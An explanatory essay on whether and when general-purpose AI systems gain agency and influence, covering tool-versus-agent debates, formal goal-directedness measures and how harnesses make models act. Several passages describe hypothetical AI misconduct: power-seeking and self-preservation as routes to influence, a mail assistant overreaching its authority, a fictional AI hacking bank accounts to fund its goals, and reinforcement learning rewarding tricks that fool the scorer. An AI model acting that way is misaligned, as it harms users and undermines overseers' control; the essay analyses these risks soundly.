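# Whether and When General-Purpose AI Systems Gain Agency and Influence

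## What it means for an AI system to have agency and influence

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, translating it and writing a program to compare it with last year's. Most today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to be useful. The public first met these models mainly as chatbots, which answer questions. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how newer products also write and run code, manage files and carry out tasks that span several applications. Some researchers hold that a sufficiently general system will become an agent, something that pursues goals by acting, and will shape its surroundings whatever its designers intend. Others hold that this happens only when people build a system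 to act, give it access and let it work unsupervised.

The disagreement is harder to follow because people use the word "agent" loosely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) lists published work that applies the word to language models playing roles in conversation, to a hierarchy of models that makes medical decisions, and to a pipeline that searches the web, runs code and automates experiments. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, cites a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI by IBM and the polling firm Morning Consult, in which 99% said they were exploring or developing agents. Readers learn little about a product from hearing it called an agent if the word fits nearly everything the industry makes, so it helps to examine one simple product in detail.

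### A mail assistant and its parts

Suppose a person asks an AI mail assistant which messages to archive. The assistant's model is the trained network alone. It takes in text (the request, senders and subject lines) and produces text, such as a list of old newsletters and delivery notices. It cannot open the mailbox or move a message on its own.

To manage a mailbox, a model needs a harness, the software around it that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions it chooses. The harness fetches the messages and places them in the model's input. When the output contains a command to archive a message, the harness passes the command to the mail program, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its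 work and has effects outside itself. It distinguishes the harness from the environment, the task world in which the system works, which here is the mailbox. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, and counts the tools as a separate component.

Permissions determine which commands the harness will carry out. In Anthropic's own applications, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The owner of the mailbox might likewise allow reading, require approval for archiving and block deletion. Finally, deployment is how a person or organisation uses the whole system, including whose mail it handles, for what purpose, and who looks at the results. The stakes are lower when the assistant handles a private mailbox full of newsletters than when the same assistant works at a hospital's appointments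 desk.

One model can therefore serve in very different products, even if it ranks messages identically in each. The simplest displays a list of messages, which the user archives by hand. In another, the harness archives the listed messages when the user clicks a button. A third runs every night without asking, checks which messages the user has moved back to the inbox, and stops archiving similar ones.

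### Influence, autonomy and decision authority

Influence is any effect of a system on people, other systems or the physical world, intended or not. A mail assistant has influence even if it only lists emails to archive. If the list includes a reminder about an unpaid bill and the user archives it with the newsletters, the user may have to pay a late fee.

Official definitions set the bar about as low. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input what to produce, such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains the same words. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*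 (2025), which explain how to read that article, add that AI systems "are not passive" and count effects on data flows and software as well as on physical objects. One of the Commission's examples of an AI system is a spam filter, which affects what its users read every day, though nobody supposes that it seeks anything. Influence in this weak sense is undisputed, but people disagree about influence that a system might seek, or might gain without anyone having decided to grant it.

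The law also distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform competently. Autonomy, objectives and influence appear only in the definition of an AI system, which a developer may build on such a model.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a human directing or checking each step. The European Commission describes a scale that runs from systems in which people operate every function by hand to systems that need no human involvement. The legal threshold is near the bottom of this scale, because a system already has some independence of action if it produces an output from a person's input without the person having specified that output exactly. The list-making assistant meets this threshold, and the nightly one is much higher on the scale. A highly autonomous system can still be simple.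 For example, a mail rule that archives everything older than thirty days can run for ten years without supervision.

Decision authority is the right, granted by people or institutions, to make a choice that takes effect. The Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that suggests a candidate to hire. The suggestion is a recommendation if people evaluate it, but becomes a decision if the organisation applies it automatically, even if the model stays the same. Simple systems can also have decision authority, as when a bank lets its software refuse every applicant below a fixed credit score.

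Authority is a right that somebody has conferred, so it also differs from a permission, which is a setting in software. A user may give the mail assistant full access to an account, including the ability to delete messages, but ask it only to archive them. If the assistant then deletes messages, it acts within its permissions but beyond its authority. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal, and an action outside what the principal authorised is called overreach.

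### Agency and subjectivity

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting and to adjust those actions based on their results. Accounts differ on what else it requires. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treat agency as a capacity and an agent as an entity that shows it. *Agency in Humans and AI* reserves "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. In practice, the two usages apply to much the same things. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes an AI agent, which perceives and acts with some autonomy to achieve specific goals, from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it for longer than a single agent would.

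Wissuchek and Zschech merge two older philosophical accounts into four conditions for agency. Interactivity means that the system and its environment affect each other. Autonomy means that the system functions without direct outside control. Adaptability means that it learns from past interactions and refines its behaviour. Normativity means that goals or objectives guide what it does. Each condition comes in degrees, and so does agency. The nightly mail assistant meets all four to some extent, since it moves messages, works alone, learns from the user's corrections and has a tidy inbox as its objective. The thirty-day rule is not adaptable because it never learns from past interactions.

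Wissuchek and Zschech include autonomy among their four conditions, so they would not recognise an agent with no autonomy, but an agent can still have very little. For example, an assistant might work through a backlog of ten thousand messages and revise its plan after each result, but have to ask before every step. It pursues a goal and adapts while a person keeps control of each action. An agent can also have almost no influence. If developers run the nightly assistant on a copy of a mailbox and then erase the copy, the assistant has acted as an agent, but its only effect outside the test is what the developers learned.

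An AI system's goals can differ from those of its designers. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. For example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, and the intended purpose of helping one department with its work. Developers encode some objectives explicitly, but people can only deduce implicit ones from the system's behaviour. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) makes a related distinction between the objectives for which people or evolution have selected an agent and the agent's own goals. Insects, for example, sustain complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, though no insect understands what those instincts achieve.

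Subjectivity means having purposes or a point of view of one's own, and on some accounts it includes self-awareness. Wissuchek and Zschech chose conditions for agency that do not require subjectivity. The standard philosophical theory explains action through mental states such as beliefs and desires. Wissuchek and Zschech consider it speculative to attribute such states to software, so they judge systems by their observable behavior. On their terms, the nightly assistant can be an agent to some degree whether or not it has a point of view. Conversely, a person who is totally paralyzed and cannot move or speak is still a subject, despite having almost no means of acting on the world.

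### Tools and agents

The best-known attempt to distinguish high ability from agency comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such a computer would be an agent and neglected the possibility that it would be a tool.

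On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. In a mail assistant, P might be the likelihood that the user will never need a message again. A tool would show the user the messages ranked by that likelihood, while an agent would archive the ones at the top.

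The argument depends on whether programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows. If they can, they can write either version of the second step. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in most or all modern software. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky concluded that people should picture AGI as a tool by default, and that describing such a program as "wanting" something is a category error.

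Some of Karnofsky's correspondents objected that even a tool must act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that a tool works with fixed data, apart perhaps from what it gathers through a few safe actions its programmers chose in advance. When more data would help, he said, it can report what to collect and why. People could then hand over parts of the collection one at a time, once they had seen those parts work as intended. Defining tool AI as a system that computes and displays answers and leaves the acting to people specifies only who takes the last step, and doesn't limit the system's influence. The writer Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky, that many drivers follow the routes Google Maps displays, which changes traffic.

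### Three routes to power

Ngo distinguishes three ways an AI system might become powerful. It may pursue power as an instrumental goal, because power helps it reach another goal. It may pursue power for its own sake. Or it may gain power without aiming at it, for example because people give it power. Ngo calls agents of the first two kinds "influence-seeking". Ngo's examples of power are self-preservation, acquiring resources, developing technology and self-improvement.

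On the first route, a mail assistant might try to get access to the company's other accounts because some of the messages it has to sort are stored there. On the second, it would collect access rights whether or not they helped with the mail. On the third, its employer is pleased with the archiving and lets it answer routine messages, then arrange meetings, then approve small invoices. After a year it has considerable power, without ever having needed a goal about power.

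Besides deliberate delegation, Ngo's third route includes systems that people have designed to accumulate power but that do not have that goal themselves, such as a program that plays the stock market very well without any understanding of how its trades affect society. Most of Ngo's report concerns the dangers of intentional behaviour, and therefore the first two routes.

### What "inevitable" can mean

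The inevitability claim is that sufficiently general systems will become agents with influence, whatever their designers intend. It has three versions, each supported by different reasons.

The conceptual version derives agency from the idea of general intelligence itself. *Why AGI could not be just a tool* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2024) argues that anything with intelligence as general as a human's would be able to live a life of its own and pursue its own aims, so a mere tool, however helpful, would not be AGI.

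One technical argument is that the methods that make AI systems capable also give them agency. Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because algorithms that learn to choose actions can also choose which data to learn from and how long to compute.

The economic version of the argument is that competition will lead to agents, because people who use agents will outperform people who use tools, and developers will build what sells. Gwern makes this argument too, and Ngo expects economic pressure to favour the training methods that produce the most agentic systems. The economic version would fail if a ban on agents were enforced, but the conceptual version doesn't depend on what the law allows.

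All three conflict with the design-dependence claim, that agency and influence depend on deployment design, permissions and oversight. Karnofsky's separable last step is an early form of this claim. Anthropic takes a similar view of present products, describing the model, harness, tools and environment as four sources of capability and potential points of oversight.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that current AI systems have no agency "in a meaningful sense", since people set their purposes from outside and what they produce is primarily the result of design decisions. Jaeger (2023), a philosopher at the University of Vienna, similarly argues from biology that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm receives its target from someone else. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the opposite position, drawing on the philosopher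 Daniel Dennett's criterion for agency. By that criterion, if treating a system as an agent is useful for explaining its behaviour, and perhaps the only way to explain it, that is good evidence that the system is an agent.

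## How to tell whether a system is an agent

People who disagree about whether AI systems have agency often require different things of an agent. Listing the capacities an agent might have, and checking a system for each, helps to show where they differ. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton list seven:

- Representation is the capacity to detect and represent features of the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it.
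- Goal-directedness is the capacity to have or acquire goals and to spend internal resources, such as energy or thought, on reaching them.
- Expectation is the capacity to estimate how valuable each available action would be, given those goals.
- Decision-making is the capacity to select an action and start it, using these estimates or other criteria.
- Planning and self-monitoring is the capacity to form and carry out sequences of actions over time.
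- Learning is the capacity to notice when results differ from expectations and to revise the expectations.
- Autonomy is the capacity to do all of this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton think that intelligence and agency develop together. They treat each capacity as a matter of degree, so an agent can be strong in some capacities and weak in others. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency, because it can only give a fixed response. A sponge larva has a little more. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a coral reef to settle. Programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict the structure of proteins do not usually count as agents, since they only predict and classify.

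Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define agents as systems that can pursue goals in many areas with little outside control, and whose actions can grow in complexity and effect. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) adopts this definition and names four components: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality.

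A chatbot, an assistant and a robot vacuum cleaner have very different profiles on these dimensions. Suppose the chatbot has no tools and no memory between conversations, while the assistant can read mail, run code and edit files. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering, checks the floor for dust from time to time, and turns itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton consider it a relatively low-profile agent. They do not rate the other two, so the entries below are rough judgements based on the definitions.

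| Dimension | Chatbot | Robot vacuum cleaner | Tool-using assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | High for anything described in text | Low: a map and a dust reading | High: also its files, tools and past steps |
| Goal-directedness | Medium: answers the current message | Medium: one fixed goal | High: pursues a task over many steps |
| Expectation | Low | Low | Medium: anticipates what a command will do |
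| Decision-making | Low: chooses only what to write | Low: start, stop or turn | High: chooses among many tools |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Medium: can write a plan but not carry it out | Low | High |
| Learning | Low: adjusts within one conversation | Low: updates its map | Medium: corrects failed steps and may keep notes |
| Autonomy | Low: waits for every message | High: cleans unattended | Low to high, depending on permissions |
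| Efficacy | Low: acts only through its reader | Low: removes dust | Low to high, depending on access |
| Goal complexity | Medium | Low | High |
| Generality | High | Very low | High |

The vacuum cleaner has more autonomy than the chatbot but far less generality. Ranking them requires deciding how much generality makes up for a lack of autonomy, and neither list provides a way to do that. The chatbot and the assistant could run on the same model, in which case much of the difference between them would come from the harness and the permissions, as the design-dependence claim predicts.

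### Changing what actions do

Formal tests are meant to rely less on judgement. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) starts from Dennett's idea that agents are systems "moved by reasons". It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

Suppose a programmer secretly swaps two commands in a mail program, so that "archive" deletes a message and "delete" archives it. A rule that archives everything older than thirty days will keep issuing "archive" and destroy the mail. An assistant that checks its results will find messages missing and, if it works out why, switch to "delete". The assistant passes the test because which command it chooses depends on what the commands do.

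To apply the test, a researcher draws a causal diagram with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables stand for events, such as which command the system issues and where the message ends up. Mechanism variables stand for the rules behind those events, such as how the system picks a command and what each command does. If changing what the commands do changes how the system picks them, the diagram contains an agent.

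*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, identifies several weaknesses in this method. Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and a researcher can draw the same situation with or without mechanism variables, in which case the procedure finds an agent in one drawing but not the other. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer and is hard to use in practice.

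### Measuring goal-directedness

Building on Dennett's criterion, MacDermott and colleagues propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts from a candidate goal, which the researcher writes as a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome. The next step is to work out how something with that goal would behave. It might be clumsy, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could achieve. For each level they take the most random behaviour that reaches it, which keeps other assumptions about the system to a minimum. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) Finally, they pick the level that best predicts what the system really does and compare it with a random guess:

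MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(d | s) − ln (1/n) ) ]

Here q is one of the predicted behaviours, and q(d | s) is the probability of action d under q when the system observes s. There are n available actions, so each has probability 1/n under random guessing. The sum Σ runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

In the simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be in either one. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. Reaching the cheese has a value of +1, and missing it has a value of −1. A random guess gives each of the two actions a probability of 1/2, and ln(1/2) is about −0.69.

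A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable. The best q gives its choice a probability of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69). That equals ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best q gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and the MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69), or about 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, because knowing its supposed goal does not improve the prediction.

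The score falls steeply when the mouse makes mistakes. A mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five gets less than a third of the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that such behaviour could be given a negative score, but they keep the simpler version.

The researchers tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated four-by-ten grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. When the agent made 10% of its moves at random, its MEG for the intended goal was 2.4. The score was 0.20 when half its moves were random, and below 0.01 when 90% were. In another experiment, the agent always played optimally, but the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score fell from 37.8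 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is trying to succeed.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. For example, if an assistant can affect next week's inbox only through how it leaves tomorrow's inbox, evidence of the longer-term goal will show up tomorrow. Researchers would not have to wait years to detect a long-term goal.

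Applying MEG to a language model is harder because the result depends on which outcomes the researcher measures. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way is maximally goal-directed towards its own output, so scoring a model on the text it writes reveals little. The measured outcome also has to include what the user asked for. Otherwise, a mail assistant told to archive newsletters on Monday and restore them on Tuesday will seem to have no stable goal. Calculating MEG also requires running alternative policies in the same environment, which may take too much computing power if the environment is realistic. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the system has none.

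### The observer's frame

Both formal tests require someone to choose the variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every test of agency requires such choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start with four conditions, taken largely from earlier work in philosophy: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice made beforehand.

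Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem of boundaries with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The same problem arises with a mail assistant, which turns text into text if the boundary is drawn around the model alone but moves messages if the boundary also includes the model's harness.

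In a causal model, whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged. This applies even where the answer seems obvious, as with a bird that flaps its wings or a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over.

Goals are even harder to identify. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, and behaviour alone cannot rule out these descriptions. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. An observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

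Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as adaptation. A program that responds differently to different inputs, but always gives the same response to the same input, is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if its rule for responding has to change.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They show convincingly that a claim about agency is incomplete without a frame. Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is harder to accept, because some frames are more useful than others. An observer who knows that a working thermostat regulates the temperature can predict what it will do when someone opens a window, while treating the broken thermostat as having a goal of 20 degrees only helps predict that it will always output 20. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power could guide the choice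 of frame.

Like agency, speed depends on the frame of reference, and physicists still measure it without difficulty. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage but moving quickly relative to the track. Similarly, the claim that a sufficiently general system must be an agent could be false of a model but true of the same model in a harness, so anyone who makes the claim needs to specify which one they mean.

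### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections can be illustrated with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. A hungry mouse that searches everywhere cannot affect whether it finds cheese, so its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for cheese is 0, the same as that of a mouse with no appetite. MEG therefore misses goals that a system has no means of achieving, so a safety test that relies on it could miss a goal that an AI system has no chance to pursue during the test. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a partial remedy by Everitt and colleagues (2025), who first estimate what a system is able to do and then check how much of that ability it uses on a task.

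It is also hard to decide how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. Each of these goals can predict the same movements. If there is a second mouse, the best move for each may depend on what the other does, and the known methods of calculating the best moves take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. AI assistants usually work among people and other programs, so their situation is more like that of the two mice.

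Some researchers hope to find a network's goals by examining its internal states. To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights (its internal numerical settings) which task it had learned, but these programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about AI agents because the networks only sorted data points into classes and had no environment to act in. They also concede that the type of program they used to read the weights might explain the failure.

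Rajcic and Søgaard accept these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They also recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations. Conditional statements about agency withstand their criticism and that of Abel and colleagues, but an unqualified statement that a system is, or is not, an agent is much harder to defend. For example, an engineer can still establish that, for a given boundary, set of outcomes and range of situations, the goal of a tidy inbox predicts an assistant's behaviour much better than chance. Another engineer who makes the same choices should get the same result.

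### Whether agency needs subjectivity

None of these tests checks whether a system has a point of view. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019), the philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that the danger of AI will come from its self-consciousness rather than its capacity. In his view, an AI system would challenge humanity if it could reflect on its own system and work out how to remake it with new rules, especially if it could also invent a language as powerful as human ones. It would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, which he believes are the source of all hostility.

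Zhao's contrast between self-consciousness and capacity is less sharp than it appears. Reflecting on one's own rules and rewriting them is itself a capacity, and an engineer could test for it without knowing whether the system experiences anything. One of Zhao's own safety proposals relies on such a test. Ding reports in *The Bostrom of China?* that Zhao has suggested building in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its programming. The device could detect the attempt without detecting awareness.

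*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes a demanding test that leaves out consciousness. The paper defines agents as systems that things can be "up to". For example, it can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its environment, the ways it can interact with that environment, and what it has learned and done as an individual. Its actions in turn change all three.

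An agent must also develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try to open every object it finds. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not yet agents by this standard, because people still prescribed what the models should learn and how. In 2023, however, Park and colleagues built a simulated town where a language model controlled characters with their own memories and plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought one could argue that these characters were genuine agents within the simulation.

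The assessment covered systems from 2023. An assistant that keeps a record of its work and uses that record to set itself new tasks would meet more of the assessment's conditions for agency, and developers can decide whether to build one.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier describes a chatbot as the dependent part of a "collaborative agent" that also includes the user, who writes the prompts and judges the answers. In Abel and colleagues' terms, this draws the boundary around both the user and the software. Van Lier objects to much looser definitions, such as one by Floridi and Sanders that counts even an earthquake as an agent because it transforms its surroundings. Under that definition, every system with influence would have agency, so asking whether one leads to the other would be pointless.

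*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) contains the most sweeping denial that AI systems are agents. For Rehak, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative course of action, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. Rehak argues that people set AI systems' purposes and that the systems behave deterministically, with ChatGPT's answers varying only because its developers built in random parameters. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator adjusts it like a tool. Rehak also objects on political grounds that calling software an agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy it.

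The philosopher Christian List also builds on Dennett's criterion but takes the opposite view in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He asks whether beliefs (representations of how things are) and desires (representations of how things should be) explain a system's behaviour well. Unlike some readers of Dennett, List does not think this makes agency a matter of interpretation. He thinks a good explanation of this kind is evidence that the agency is real, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

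List responds to the point about determinism by arguing that we can describe the same system at several levels. A person is a biophysical system in which neurons fire, but we explain why that person raised an arm in a committee meeting by their intention to vote "yes". The intention caused the action if the person would have raised the arm in similar circumstances with that intention, and would not have raised it without that intention. The exact pattern of firing neurons is too specific to meet these conditions. List applies the same reasoning to software. If an assistant's representations and goals make this kind of difference to what it does, a complete description of its algorithm does not show that it lacks agency.

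Some evidence counts against Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation. List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that stayed stable when the researchers varied the prompts. They also identified individual neurons that reliably encoded coordinates. These findings don't show that the models have beliefs, let alone desires.

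Design decisions and goals can also both explain the same event. A developer's choices explain why a mail assistant aims to keep an inbox tidy, and that aim helps explain why it archived a particular newsletter. Chai and Railton acknowledge that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, but call these systems agents because they form their own plans and smaller goals. Rehak's point about responsibility does not depend on denying that these systems are agents. Employees are agents, and their employer may still have to answer for what they do at work.

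### How people assign responsibility

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so it matters how ordinary people judge the part an AI system played in an event. Carro and Lagnado tested this with participants from the United Kingdom and the United States, who read a fictional story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. The participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each had caused the losses. One experiment compared three versions of the story, with these average ratings:

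| Version of the story | AI system | User |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the goal (making money) and the means (hacking) | 62 | 82 |
| The user chooses the goal and the AI chooses the means | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chooses both | 78 | 48 |

Blame ratings followed the same pattern. Carro and Lagnado see an effect of autonomy, but the user's intentions also differ, since the user asks for a crime in the first version and only for money in the second. That difference could explain much of the fall from 82 to 51. In the third version the AI has far more freedom, since it decides to seek power and hacks the accounts to fund that goal. Yet its causal rating was not significantly different from its rating in the second. Participants seem to have cared a good deal about who chose the crime, and little about whether the AI had also chosen the goal behind it.

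Another experiment swapped the roles and gives better evidence that people treat humans and AI systems differently. When a user told an AI to hack the accounts and it obeyed, participants gave the AI a causal rating of 62. When an AI told a human to do it and the human obeyed, they gave the human a rating of 84. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse than an AI.

They also added the developer to the story, as a company that had skipped its security evaluations or ignored the results. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

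In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78, the language model 69 and the user 25. The user's rating was 51 when the story presented the AI as a single system, even though the user did the same thing in both versions. Participants were judging an invented case, and people might judge differently on a real jury. If the effect carries over, the way an accident report divides an AI system into parts could change how much responsibility readers assign to the person who gave the instruction.

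## How a language model becomes a system that acts

Dividing an AI system into a planner and a tool can change whom people blame for what the system does. Engineers make a similar division when they build an AI system. The planner is a language model, which developers train in several stages, and other software turns the model's text into actions.

### From predicting text to completing tasks

Developers first train the model to predict text. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

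loss = − Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it. The sum runs over the whole text. Suppose a training text reads "Your invoice is overdue". The word "overdue" adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. People write about how they plan, argue and solve problems, so a model that predicts their writing well has to capture a good deal about these activities.

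At this stage the model only continues text. If a user types "Which of these emails should I archive?", the most likely continuation may be another question, as on a help forum. In instruction training, developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model on them in the same way as before. They usually also have people or other models compare answers, and train the model to produce answers like the higher-rated ones. After this training, the model tends to answer the question, and it can write commands in a fixed format that a program can read.

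In the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks, nobody has to supply the right answer. The model attempts a task many times, and a program scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code the model wrote. In the simplest method, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ ln p(attempt)

where R is the attempt's score, b is the average score, and ∇ ln p(attempt) is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that attempt more likely. Suppose a model tries eight times to find an unpaid bill in a simulated mailbox and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, so training makes whatever the model did in the two successful attempts more likely. That might be a useful habit, such as searching again with a different word when the first search finds nothing.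 It might also be a trick that fooled the scoring program.

An attempt can include dozens of commands to outside programs, so this stage trains the model to choose actions according to their results. It works best where a program can check success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

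### The agent loop

The computer scientist Ian Foster calls the trained model "stateless", because it keeps nothing from one run to the next. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes an agent as such a model placed in a lasting loop of perception, reasoning and action. The harness runs this loop, which in outline is short:

```
context = system prompt + tool descriptions + user's request
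repeat until finished or out of steps:
    output = model(context)
    if output contains a tool call:
        if permissions allow it (or the user approves it):
            result = run the tool call
        else:
            result = "not permitted"
        context = context + output + result
    else:
        show output to the user
        finished
```

Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to archive newsletters more than a month old. On the first pass, the model outputs a search command. The harness runs the search and adds forty results to the context, the text that the model receives as input. On the second pass, the model outputs a command to archive all forty messages, but the mail program returns an error for three of them, which are in a locked folder. The harness adds the error to the context. On the third pass, the model could try to unlock the folder, or leave the three messages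 alone and report the problem. If it writes a report with no command in it, the loop ends.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The assistant can adjust to the error only because the harness puts the result back into the model's input. If that line were removed from the loop, the model would issue commands without any information about whether they had worked.

Foster distinguishes such an agent from ordinary automation by when its course of action comes into existence. A mail rule carries out steps that someone wrote in advance, whereas the assistant's sequence of searching, archiving and dealing with the locked folder did not exist until the user made the request. Foster adds that any agent is limited by its available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power.

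### Tools, memory, scheduling and sub-agents

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) points out that tools determine what an agent can observe as well as what it can do. If a developer connects the mail assistant to a calendar, the assistant can move a meeting and also find out that a message about "Thursday" refers to a meeting. An assistant that can send mail but not read the sent folder might answer the same customer twice.

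Memory carries information from one session to the next. Often the model writes notes to a file, and the harness adds them to the context at the start of the next session. The assistant can then keep applying a correction its user made in an earlier session, but it can also keep repeating a mistake recorded in the notes, because a false note looks the same to the model as a true one.

Scheduling lets the assistant's loop start without anyone sending a request. A timer or an event, such as a new message arriving, can start the same loop while the user is asleep. A developer can add scheduling with a few lines of ordinary software, without a better model.

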